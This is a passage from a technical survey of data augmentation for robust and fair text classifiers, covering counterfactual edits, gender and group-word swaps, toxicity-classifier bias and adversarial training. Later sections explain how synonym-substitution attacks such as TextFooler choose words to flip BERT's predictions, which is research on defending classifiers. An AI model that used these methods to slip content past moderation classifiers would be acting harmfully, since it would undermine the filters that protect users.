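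These models also assume that the effects of features add up, so they cannot represent "not" reversing the meaning of "good". They describe regression on unlimited data, which can behave quite differently from gradient descent on a small dataset. In Puli and colleagues' artificial task, regression on unlimited data would have used only the feature that always equalled the label, but their classifier relied on the shortcut.

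Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and present it as a source of hypotheses. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption of linearity but tested their analysis only on images.

### Newer edits on texts from other sources

Later methods tried to fix incomplete edits in different ways. Dixit and colleagues cite Joshi and He's results to support the varied edits in CORE. With CORE edits to only a small share of the data, the reported gains over ordinary augmentation are up to 4.5% for inference and 6.2% for sentiment on difficult and out-of-domain tests. Howard and colleagues rewrote more of each sentence and, in some settings, matched the performance of human edits on sentiment data from other sources. Both results fit the linear model, in which wider coverage and a small share of edits each reduce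 the harm from incomplete edits.

Fan and colleagues changed the training and kept the edits as they were. They treated the original and edited data as two separate sources and pushed the classifier toward features that predict the label in both. They also added a penalty to keep its representation of the irrelevant features similar between each original text and its edited version. The method raised out-of-domain accuracy by 1.0% to 5.9%.

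*iFlip*, the newest comparison, tests both human edits and edits by OLMo2-7B, an open language model. Adding human edits of film reviews raised accuracy on SST's single sentences from 67.4% to 85.6%. For natural language inference, edits to the hypothesis raised accuracy on MNLI from 34.9% to 52.1% but lowered it from 35.0% to 30.1% on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool language models. Edits to the premise raised MNLI accuracy only to 37.5%.

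These gains are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The baseline trained only on the originals, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The baseline also scored just 40.9% on SNLI itself, where guessing would score about 33%. Huang and colleagues' comparison with equal-sized training sets is still the stronger test for inference.

The language model's edits also had uneven effects on news classification. They raised accuracy on the original source, AG News, from 66.9% to between 77.9% and 81.8%, depending on the feedback that guided the edits. But they lowered accuracy on BBC articles from 62.8% to between 42.5% and 48.6%.

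*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that language models, like the crowd workers, often just add "not" when asked to flip a label, even when this leaves the correct label unchanged. In classifiers trained on six languages together, the models' edits raised accuracy on English inference by 1.2 to 2.4 points but lowered it on Swahili by 1.3 to 3.8 points. *Macro* (2026) likewise found that edits from simple prompting lowered accuracy on two multilingual datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a model trained to write them raised it on both.

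## Fairness tests: changing group words and keeping the label

Fairness research mostly uses edits that change the words a model should ignore and keep the label, whereas a label-flipping edit weakens the link between the label and the words it leaves unchanged. A program finds and changes words for groups of people, such as "he" and "she", using a word list. The edit that turned "My Kindle copy was boring" into "My paperback copy was boring" works the same way.

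### Swapping gender words

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, worked mainly on coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", "he" refers to the doctor, and so would "she". They therefore added a copy of every training text with the gendered words swapped and the correct answer unchanged. The swapped pairs include he/she, actor/actress and king/queen. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, independently developed a similar method.

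To keep the copies sensible, the program changes "her" to "him" or "his" depending on its grammatical role. It also leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth".

Lu and colleagues measured bias by putting about 60 occupations into simple sentences and comparing the model's score for linking the occupation to "he" with its score for "she":

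bias = average over occupations of |average over sentences of (score with "he" − score with "she")|

They also tested a language model, which predicts the next word, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to each occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". They measured the model's quality by its perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model and swap | Performance before and after | Bias before and after |
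|---|---|---|
| First coreference model, with exceptions | F1 67.2, 67.4 | 3.00, 1.03 |
| Second coreference model, with exceptions | F1 69.1, 69.0 | 2.95, 0.93 |
| Language model, with exceptions | perplexity 83.4, 84.0 | 0.054, 0.029 |
| Language model, every gendered word swapped | perplexity 83.4, 83.6 | 0.054, 0.008 |

Augmentation reduced bias in the coreference models by about two thirds, with almost no drop in accuracy. During ordinary training, bias grew as the loss fell, so the models were learning the stereotypes because these helped them fit the data.

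The test has the same weakness as Chen and Ji's coherence score, because the same swap produces both the training copies and the test sentences. Lu and colleagues expected the full swap to remove nearly all the bias they measured. A harder test would check for stereotypes in words that are not on the swap list.

### Pairing names and repairing grammar

The exception for named people can strengthen gender bias in the training data. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text about Tom that continues, "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the program copies the sentence unchanged, so the training data now links "he" with "executive" twice.

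Their remedy was to swap first names as well. Using US Social Security records, they paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, matching names on two properties:

- How common the name is. If "James" became "Sybil", the few real Sybils would be lost among men's stories, and "Sybil" would become another word with male associations.
- How strongly it belongs to one gender. If "Taylor" became "John", many of the Taylors would have been men already, and the swap would change nothing.

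They also stopped adding copies, because duplication gives a text odd statistics, such as nearly every word occurring an even number of times. Instead, each document had a 50% chance of having its group words swapped, and only one version went into the training data.

They tested this on word vectors trained on news and on Wikipedia. Before treatment, the 1,000 words most associated with a gender formed separate male and female clusters. Treatment reduced a measure of that separation by 58% on the news data and 39% on Wikipedia, and methods without name swaps reduced it far less. A classifier trained on some of the treated Wikipedia vectors still predicted the other words' original gender association with 88.9% accuracy. Some of the remaining clustering may be legitimate, since "engineer" and "car" are related for reasons other than gender.

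The word list can also introduce bias. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although it has become neutral. Any list of male and female pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

In languages with grammatical gender, changing one word breaks the sentence. The Spanish "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) has to become "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta", with four changed words. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, did this in four steps:

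1. Analyse the sentence's grammar, including which word depends on which.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other words must change. A statistical model scores every combination of genders, multiplying a score for how well each pair of linked words agrees by a bonus for each word that stays the same.
4. Produce the new form of each changed word.

The program got 90% of the word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. But most words in a sentence need no change, and the program missed about a quarter of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine and leave "escritor" masculine, because two nouns joined by "and" need not agree in gender.

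Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on the augmented text and compared the log-probabilities of phrases such as "el ingeniero bueno" and "la ingeniera buena" (the good engineer). For this pair, the gap in favour of the masculine phrase was 3.71 with the original text, 3.85 after swapping only the nouns, and 1.96 after the full repair. After the noun-only swap, the model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno". Across four languages, the full repair reduced the gap by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

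### Adding harmless comments about groups

Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments, have a similar problem with words such as "gay" and "Muslim". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

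They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-flagged terms, rather than editing comments. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of texts containing it to the overall share. By the estimate above, every 100 comments containing "gay" would need about 500 harmless passages. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier could otherwise have used length to tell the new passages from toxic comments.

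The test used 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". A control classifier trained with 4,620 extra random Wikipedia passages showed whether more data alone would help. AUC in the table is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. The spread is the sum, over all group terms, of the difference between the error rate for sentences with that term and the overall error rate.

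| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | Spread of false alarms | Spread of missed toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With passages containing the terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

With about 50 terms, the spread for one classifier could not exceed 50, so these figures probably add up all ten training runs. In that case, the average difference in false-alarm rate fell from about 15 percentage points per term to a little over 10. The control rules out the amount of data as the cause. But two thirds of the difference remained, and template sentences are much simpler than real comments.

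### The Perspective service

Jigsaw also ran Perspective API, a service that gave publishers and platforms toxicity scores for comments. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model did well on its test data before release, and the team had checked the human labels for accuracy. Users discovered the false alarms on comments that named groups. A second audit traced these false alarms to the training data, where most comments with words for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic.

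This service did use Dixon and colleagues' method. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) compared two of the service's public models, one of them described as trained with the method. They tested the models on the template sentences and on a new collection of nearly 2 million real comments, 450,000 of which were marked with the groups they mentioned. Their measures do not depend on a cut-off score, which suits a service whose customers choose their own. One measure is the chance that a harmless comment mentioning a given group scores lower than a toxic comment that does not mention that group.

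These comparisons measure the models' scores on labelled text. They don't show whether websites then removed fewer comments by mistake, which also depends on the cut-off score for removal and on how moderators used the scores. This is now hard for outsiders to check. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model changed over time without version numbers or disclosure, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

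### Swapping, hiding and penalising

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They took 50 group terms, used 35 in training and held out most of the rest for testing, and compared three remedies on 160,000 Wikipedia comments:

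- Swapping: add copies of the comments with other group terms and the same label.
- Hiding: replace every group term with one special token, so that the classifier knows that a group is present but not which one.
- Penalising: leave the labels alone, but add a second loss that grows with the difference between the classifier's scores for a comment and its swapped copy.

With g for the score before its conversion to a probability, the loss for the last remedy is

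cross-entropy + λ × |g(comment) − g(swapped comment)|

where λ sets how much the difference matters. The gap in the table is the average change in predicted probability when one term replaces another in a short harmless comment from a different forum.

| Training | Gap, 35 trained terms | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
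| Swapping | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Hiding | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Swapping had little effect, and on harmless template sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. One likely reason is the number of terms. With one pair, such as "he" and "she", adding a swapped copy of every text makes both words appear equally often with each label. With 35 terms and one random copy per comment, the copies containing "gay" come from comments about all the other groups. If 58% of the original comments with "gay" were toxic and 12% of an equal number of copies were, the combined toxic share would fall only to 35%. The penalty compares the two versions of a comment directly, so it does not depend on how often each term appears in toxic comments.

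With hiding, the classifier rated both example sentences 61% likely to be toxic, so it treated them equally but flagged both at the usual 50% cut-off. None of the remedies helped much with terms missing from the training list.

All the classifiers had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on ordinary comments. On comments that mention groups, the penalty and hiding made the classifier better at passing harmless comments but worse at catching toxic ones. Google has since released the penalty as a tool for developers. The guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, demonstrates it on a classifier with a bias similar to Perspective's, but this is not evidence that a live service has used it.

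### Swaps that change the correct label

Some of the missed toxic comments show that swapping group words can change the correct label. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so the two should get different labels. Similarly, a stereotype that demeans one group may mean nothing when applied to another. In these cases the method can hurt the group it was meant to protect, both because adding the swapped copy with the old label puts a wrong example into the training data and because the penalty pushes the classifier to treat the insult and the harmless phrase alike.

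Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught but the one with the strong penalty missed. One of the researchers judged that some swap of group words would change the correct label for 27 of these comments, but for none of the 20 comments where the penalty corrected a mistake. Label-changing swaps therefore seem to explain about a third of the missed comments, but not the other 56.

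They tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. If "Some people are gay" is harmless, most swapped versions will be too, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic because of the particular group it mentions. One exception is a harmless comment about "black power", which a swap turns into "white power". The restriction failed because the penalty also affected toxic comments. With a penalty of λ = 1 on harmless comments alone, the average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier had learned nearly identical internal representations for all the group terms, so it could no longer distinguish them in any comment.

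A program that swaps words from a list of terms cannot tell when a swap makes the label wrong, so a person, or a model that understands the sentence, has to check. Some swaps keep the label correct but produce odd text. For example, if "Christians" becomes "Jews" in "Christians go to church", then "church" must also become "synagogue" for the sentence to sound natural.

### Label-flipping edits and false alarms

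Label-flipping edits carry the opposite risk. Suppose an editor makes a sexist statement harmless by changing "women" to "children". In the edited data, "women" appears with the label "sexist" and "children" with "not sexist", so the classifier learns to decide the label from the group word. This follows from the linear models in the previous section, where the features that an edit changes keep their weight.

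Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether such training causes false alarms on harmless texts that mention groups. They trained logistic regression and BERT either on original texts alone or on a mix of original texts and versions edited by crowd workers or experts. Edited texts made up half of the hate-speech mix and a quarter of the sexism mix, where every edit turned a sexist text into a harmless one. They tested the models on tweets containing words for groups and on HateCheck, 3,728 short texts written to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. Each cell gives the error rate, in per cent, after training without edits and then with them.

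| Task and test | Classifier | False alarms | Missed harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | BERT | 36, 43 | 44, 24 |
| Hate speech, tweets | Logistic regression | 12, 31 | 93, 53 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24, 8 | 35, 13 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 45, 50 | 47, 28 |
| Sexism, tweets | BERT | 16, 37 | 64, 33 |
| Sexism, tweets | Logistic regression | 19, 29 | 71, 56 |
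| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32, 49 | 57, 41 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 32, 60 | 65, 32 |

False alarms rose in seven of the eight comparisons. In the exception, BERT learned from the edits not to flag sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

However, the classifiers with edits missed fewer harmful texts in every row. A classifier that flags more texts will have more false alarms and fewer misses even if it is no worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Logistic regression without edits had few false alarms on the hate-speech tweets largely because it flagged almost nothing. The average of the two error rates fell in seven of the eight rows, so the classifiers with edits were mostly better overall. A measure without a cut-off, such as AUC, would show how much of the rise in false alarms a stricter cut-off could undo.

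The evidence of harm is clearer on texts from the same source as the training data. On the texts that mentioned groups, the average of the two error rates rose in all four comparisons, and BERT's false-alarm rate for sexism rose from 21% to 41%. A lower rate of missed abuse elsewhere does little to help people whose harmless posts about sexism are removed.

The kind of edit mattered too. Sen and colleagues separated edits to the group words from more general edits, such as adding "not". On HateCheck, BERT classifiers trained only on edits to group words had the highest false-alarm rates. For hate speech, an equal mix of both kinds reduced the false alarms without lowering the F1 score. This matches Joshi and He's finding that varied edits do less harm than edits of one type. A classifier can have this problem and still be accurate on edited texts, because one that treats "women" as a sign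 of sexism will do well on test edits that remove the word.

### Treating several biases at once

*CoBA* (2025) combines a label-flipping edit with a gender swap. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first breaks a text into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The method then checks which words each of five trained classifiers relies on. The language model flips the label by rewriting the triples that contain words most of the classifiers rely on. It keeps the triples that contain words only a few rely on, which are more likely to be irrelevant cues. The program swaps gender words, shuffles and drops some of the remaining triples, and has the language model write a new text from the result.

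Adding these texts raised BERT's accuracy from 92.8% to 94.9% on SST, from 91.5% to 95.4% on full-length IMDB reviews, and from 52.3% to 87.2% on IMDB reviews edited by people. Much of the last gain comes from a weak baseline, since Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored slightly above 87.2% without training on any edits.

For gender bias, the researchers trained BERT further as a language model on the IMDB reviews and the new texts. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, and a score of 50 is ideal. The model scored 51.4 and 52.0, compared with 58.6 and 59.7 after training on the reviews alone.

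These scores do not show that a sentiment classifier trained on the same texts would ignore gender, and a small calculation suggests it might not. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews with "he" are positive and 80 of 100 with "she" are negative. Adding a copy of each review with only the gender word swapped would give each word 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. If the copies' labels are flipped too, the 80 positive "he" reviews produce 80 negative "she" reviews, and the combined data still has four positive "he" reviews for every negative one, so the correlation between gender and sentiment is unchanged.

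The gender swap also lowered accuracy on IMDB. Rebuilding the texts without swapping or shuffling gave 94.9% accuracy, and adding only the swap reduced this to 92.9%. Shuffling alone gave 95.7%, and shuffling with the swap gave 95.4%. Some of the swaps were incomplete. For example, "She talks to her boyfriend" became "A man talks to his boyfriend", which is grammatical but leaves "boyfriend" unswapped. The researchers did not test racial bias, where no list of opposites exists and a swap is more likely to change the label.

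## Tests under attack: training on adversarially chosen synonyms

The fairness methods took their replacements from a fixed list of group words, whereas a synonym attack chooses them by watching how the classifier's answers change. Adversarial training turns the attack's successes into training data:

1. Train a classifier on the original texts.
2. Attack it on those same texts, replacing words until its answer changes.
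3. Add each altered text that fooled it, with the label of the text it came from.
4. Retrain on the originals and the altered texts together.
5. Attack the new classifier and repeat, since its weak points will have moved.

Many studies stop after one round. They report either after-attack accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right after an attacker has tried to alter them, or the attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified texts on which it changes the answer. With clean accuracy meaning accuracy on unaltered texts,

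after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

### How TextFooler and PWWS choose words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack. Like the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, it uses only the classifier's probabilities and finds synonyms with word vectors. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the prediction changes. Starting with the top-ranked word and skipping words like "the", it collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours. It keeps those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original, as scored by a separate network. If a remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, the attack ends. Otherwise TextFooler inserts the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

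On the MR film-review sentences, this attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. Replacing the same share of words at random lowered accuracy only to 68.3%, so the ranking accounts for much of the drop.

PWWS takes its candidate replacements from WordNet's synonyms. According to *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025), it chooses which words to replace by combining each word's importance with the change in the classifier's probabilities. It does not otherwise check that replacements preserve meaning.

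The substitutes are often rare in the classifier's training data. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted word occurrences in the training data of AG News, a set of news items in four classes. The words that TextFooler replaced had a median of 736 occurrences, and their substitutes had a median of 18. About 67% of the replaced words were relatively most frequent in the correct class, compared with only 25% of the substitutes, the rate expected by chance with four classes. So the attack works partly by introducing words that happen to be associated with another label.

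### Keeping the altered text or deleting the word

Chen and Ji used Alzantot and colleagues' attack to find words to delete when making their no-class examples. Adversarial training uses the same kind of attack differently. If replacing "boring" with "dull" changes the classifier's answer, the deletion method treats "boring" as evidence for the label, whereas adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore the replacement.

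The two methods therefore fail in different cases. When an attack replaces "film" with "movie", deletion wrongly treats "film" as a sentiment word, while adversarial training harmlessly teaches the model that both versions have the same label. When an attack replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", deletion still identifies a relevant word, but adversarial training teaches the model to label an enthusiastic text "negative".

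Ordinary adversarial training also does little to separate relevant words from cues. Suppose the simple additive classifier gives "My Kindle copy was boring" a 0.88 probability of being negative, but only 0.30 when "dull" replaces "boring". One training step on both texts then pushes "boring" toward "negative" by 0.12, "dull" by 0.70, and "Kindle", which is in both texts, by 0.82. But the attack succeeds most easily where the cue already favours the wrong answer, as in a positive review by a Kindle owner, and training on altered copies of those reviews pushes "Kindle" toward "positive". Whether the cue ends up weaker or stronger depends on which reviews the attack succeeds on.

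### Early results with adversarial training

After Jin and colleagues added one round of TextFooler's successful adversarial examples to BERT's training data, its accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on MR with 7,382 altered texts and five random seeds, and found no significant change in robustness.

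Hauser and colleagues got mixed results from adversarial training on larger datasets. One round lowered TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85.0% to 56.2%, but on Yelp reviews the rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1%. They compared this with a faster method that replaces important words with randomly chosen neighbours during training, without checking whether the result fools the classifier. This method lowered the success rates to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp, and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.25 points. It took about 5.5 hours on AG News and 9 on Yelp, compared with 45 and 57 for adversarial training. The comparison is uneven because the faster method ran for twelve passes over the data and adversarial training for two, but it raises doubts about whether the altered texts need to be adversarial.

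### FLAT: word masks and matched importance

A classifier can label a text correctly before and after an attack, but for different reasons. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) gives the example of an adversarially trained LSTM that classified "jacquot's tosca is a treat" as positive both times. Integrated gradients ranked "treat" as the most important word in the original and "is" as the most important in the altered version. Chen and Ji argue that such a classifier will fail on the next attack, and they designed a training method, FLAT, to make it handle a word and its substitute the same way.

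FLAT gives every word in the vocabulary an importance score between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the word's vector. During training, each word in a text passes through to the classifier with a probability equal to its score, and a mask hides it otherwise. At test time nothing is random, and FLAT multiplies each word's vector by its score. The classifier and the scores learn together, by minimising

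loss = cross-entropy on original and altered texts − β × entropy of the masks + γ × sum of |score(word) − score(substitute)|

The last sum runs over the words that the attack replaced. β and γ set how much the second and third terms count.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a mask is. It is highest, at 0.69, for a score of 0.5, and falls to 0.33 for a score of 0.9. Because the loss rewards entropy, most words' scores stay near 0.5, and a word's score moves toward 1 only if letting the word through improves the predictions enough to outweigh the drop in entropy. The scores of words that mislead the classifier move toward 0. The third term adds a penalty when a word and its substitute have different scores. If "boring" has 0.9 and "dull" has 0.5, the penalty is 0.4γ, and training brings the two scores closer. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, regardless of how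 important either word is.

Each word has the same score in every context, so "treat" counts as much in a review as in a sentence about medicine.

The attack and the retraining alternate three to five times, and each attack targets the latest version of the classifier. For comparison, Chen and Ji ran ordinary adversarial training for the same number of rounds.

### What FLAT changed

The table shows results on SST for classifiers trained and tested with TextFooler. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, adversarial training and FLAT, in that order. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT. Agreement measures how similarly integrated gradients ranks the words before and after the attack, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

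| Classifier | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.40, 82.32, 84.79 | 5.05, 12.36, 17.76 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.58 |
| CNN | 84.18, 82.15, 83.09 | 1.98, 2.53, 37.07 | 0.46, 0.52, 0.70 |
| BERT | 91.32, 91.38, 91.54 | 4.72, 5.60, 12.41 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.44 |
| DeBERTa | 94.18, 94.40, 94.29 | 5.22, 7.96, 11.59 | 0.64, 0.60, 0.70 |

With BERT, FLAT more than doubled the after-attack accuracy of either alternative, but TextFooler still succeeded on about 86% of the texts that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack. Gains were larger on some other datasets. On full IMDB reviews, for example, BERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 3.84% to 23.28% with adversarial training and to 28.35% with FLAT.

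FLAT had higher after-attack accuracy than adversarial training in all 32 combinations of four classifiers, four datasets and two attacks. That consistency is better evidence than any single gap, because some gaps are tiny and others, such as the CNN's 37.07%, are suspiciously large. The same CNN, trained on TextFooler's texts, scored 42.56% against PWWS, but a CNN trained with FLAT on PWWS's texts scored only 14.83% against that attack. Training on the attack used in the test should help at least as much as training on a different one, so the high figures probably reflect something particular to that CNN or its settings.

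FLAT raised agreement between explanations in all 32 combinations, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it in 12. The largest drop was for BERT on AG News, where agreement fell from 0.39 to 0.25 even though after-attack accuracy rose from 11.84% to 30.67%.

Higher agreement means that the explanation is more stable, but not that the classifier relies on the right words. A classifier that based its predictions for both versions on "Kindle" would have perfect agreement. The measure also somewhat favours FLAT, because integrated gradients partly reflects how strongly FLAT scales each word, and the penalty makes that scaling similar for a word and its substitute.

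Chen and Ji tested whether the gains carried over to six other attacks, using the SST classifiers trained on TextFooler's texts. The genetic attack is the one from Alzantot and colleagues, and in BAE a language model proposes the replacements. Each cell again gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training and FLAT.

| Attack | BERT, after-attack accuracy | CNN, after-attack accuracy |
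|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 11.70, 13.01, 15.93 | 8.29, 8.68, 42.56 |
| Genetic | 32.24, 34.49, 35.31 | 20.32, 16.42, 55.02 |
| IGA | 9.72, 10.87, 15.93 | 7.85, 6.26, 46.35 |
| PSO | 6.26, 6.64, 9.50 | 5.60, 5.60, 10.38 |
| CLARE | 0.86, 1.04, 5.29 | 1.48, 1.04, 17.57 |
| BAE | 35.31, 36.74, 37.56 | 37.12, 35.48, 48.38 |

FLAT scored highest every time, including with the LSTM and DeBERTa. Adversarial training made the CNN slightly more vulnerable to four of the six attacks.

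An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, used the LSTM on SST.

| Terms kept | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and matching penalty | 84.79 | 17.76 |
| Entropy only | 83.96 | 9.99 |
| Matching penalty only | 84.34 | 8.18 |
| Neither | 84.40 | 8.35 |

Without the entropy term, nearly all the scores went to 1, so they didn't show which words were important. The penalty seems to add almost 8 points, but the size of that gain is uncertain. With neither term, FLAT scored 8.35%, although it should then amount to ordinary adversarial training, which scored 12.36% in the main experiment. A 4-point difference between two nearly equivalent methods suggests that these figures vary a good deal from run to run.

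The penalty was also very weak at the settings used, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.001. Raising "dull" from 0.5 to 0.9 to match "boring" would reduce the penalty by 0.0004, but the entropy term would add about 0.04 to the loss. Unless the code scales the terms differently from the formula, most of the pressure to treat the two words alike must come from the cross-entropy on the altered texts.

### Cheaper attacks and WordNet substitutions

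Attacking thousands of training texts is slow, so most studies attack them only once or attack only some of them. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) presents a faster attack called *Attacking to Training*, or A2T. It ranks all the words at once by their gradients instead of deleting them one by one, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller network. In a timing test, it took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. It is also stricter, changing at most 10% of the words and accepting only close synonyms.

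Training with A2T made BERT much more resistant to that attack, whose success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 12.7%. The benefit against TextFooler was smaller and less consistent. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, barely changed on MR (91.6% to 90.6%) and rose slightly on Yelp (55.9% to 57.9%).

The IMDB result also shows that a defence can look much stronger in one test than in another. The retrained BERT correctly classified 94% of the altered texts that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler ran a new attack on the retrained classifier, it succeeded on 66% of the texts. A classifier can learn to handle a fixed set of altered texts and still be vulnerable to new ones.

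Clean accuracy rose in six of eight comparisons with A2T, and so did out-of-domain accuracy. A second version of the attack, which took its replacements from a language model, lowered clean accuracy in all eight comparisons, by up to 3 points. This version probably produced more texts with the wrong label, because a language model proposes words that fit the sentence, and "bad" fits "the film was ..." as well as "good" does.

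The evidence that A2T improves interpretability is weaker. It comes from a form of comprehensiveness test, which removes the words that LIME ranked highest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. For BERT on IMDB the average fall grew from 7.78 to 10.74, but on MR and Yelp it grew by less than 1, and for RoBERTa the changes were all below 0.5. A larger fall may mean only that the classifier depends on fewer words, and the test again relies on text broken by removing words.

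LexicalAT, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *LexicalAT*, replaces the search with a second network, the generator. For every word the generator picks one of five actions: keep it, or replace it with a WordNet synonym, a more general word, a more specific one, or a "neighbour", meaning a word with the same parent in WordNet, as "fox" and "wolf" have. Its reward is the fall in the log-probability of the correct label:

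reward = log p(label given original) − log p(label given altered text)

The generator learns by trial and error which replacements hurt the classifier most, while the classifier trains on the altered texts and the originals in turn. On SST, an ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell from 80.61% on the original test texts to 69.91% on versions altered by one such generator. The LSTM trained with LexicalAT scored 81.60% on the originals and 76.44% on the altered versions. The altered texts were a fixed set, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a fresh attack.

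The studies disagree about clean accuracy. The table counts how often each method beat ordinary training, and gives the average change in percentage points.

| Training method | Clean accuracy higher | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as run for the FLAT study | 11 of 32 | −0.7 |
| FLAT | 18 of 32 | 0.0 |
| A2T, close synonyms | 6 of 8 | +0.2 |
| A2T, language model's replacements | 0 of 8 | −1.3 |
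| LexicalAT | 12 of 12 | +0.7 |

LexicalAT beat ordinary training in every comparison partly because its best figures come from different sets of replacement types on different datasets. With all types allowed, the CNN scored 80.18% on SST and 74.84% on a second set of film reviews, both below ordinary training (80.62% and 75.85%). Across the six comparisons that have both figures, the average gain is 0.8 points with the best set of types and 0.2 points with all types. If Xu and colleagues chose the types by test accuracy, the 0.8-point gain is an overestimate.

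With that correction, adversarial training yields almost no gain on clean texts, and whether it causes a loss seems to depend on the quality of the substitutes. Morris and colleagues saw the same pattern on MR, where training on TextFooler's texts lowered BERT's accuracy slightly and training on a smaller set of better texts raised it slightly.

### Whether the label survives the substitution

All of these methods assume that the altered text keeps its label. In the FLAT example, TextFooler turned "jacquot's tosca is a treat" into "jacquot's tosca is a cure". The new sentence is odd and not obviously praise, but FLAT trains on such texts as positive and trains the model to give "treat" and "cure" similar importance. LexicalAT replaced "disappointing" with "fail" to produce "the most fail woody allen film ever". Jin and colleagues list faulty substitutions of their own, such as "testify" for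 "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. In natural language inference, even a reasonable substitute can make the label wrong. For example, a premise about a kid running implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is.

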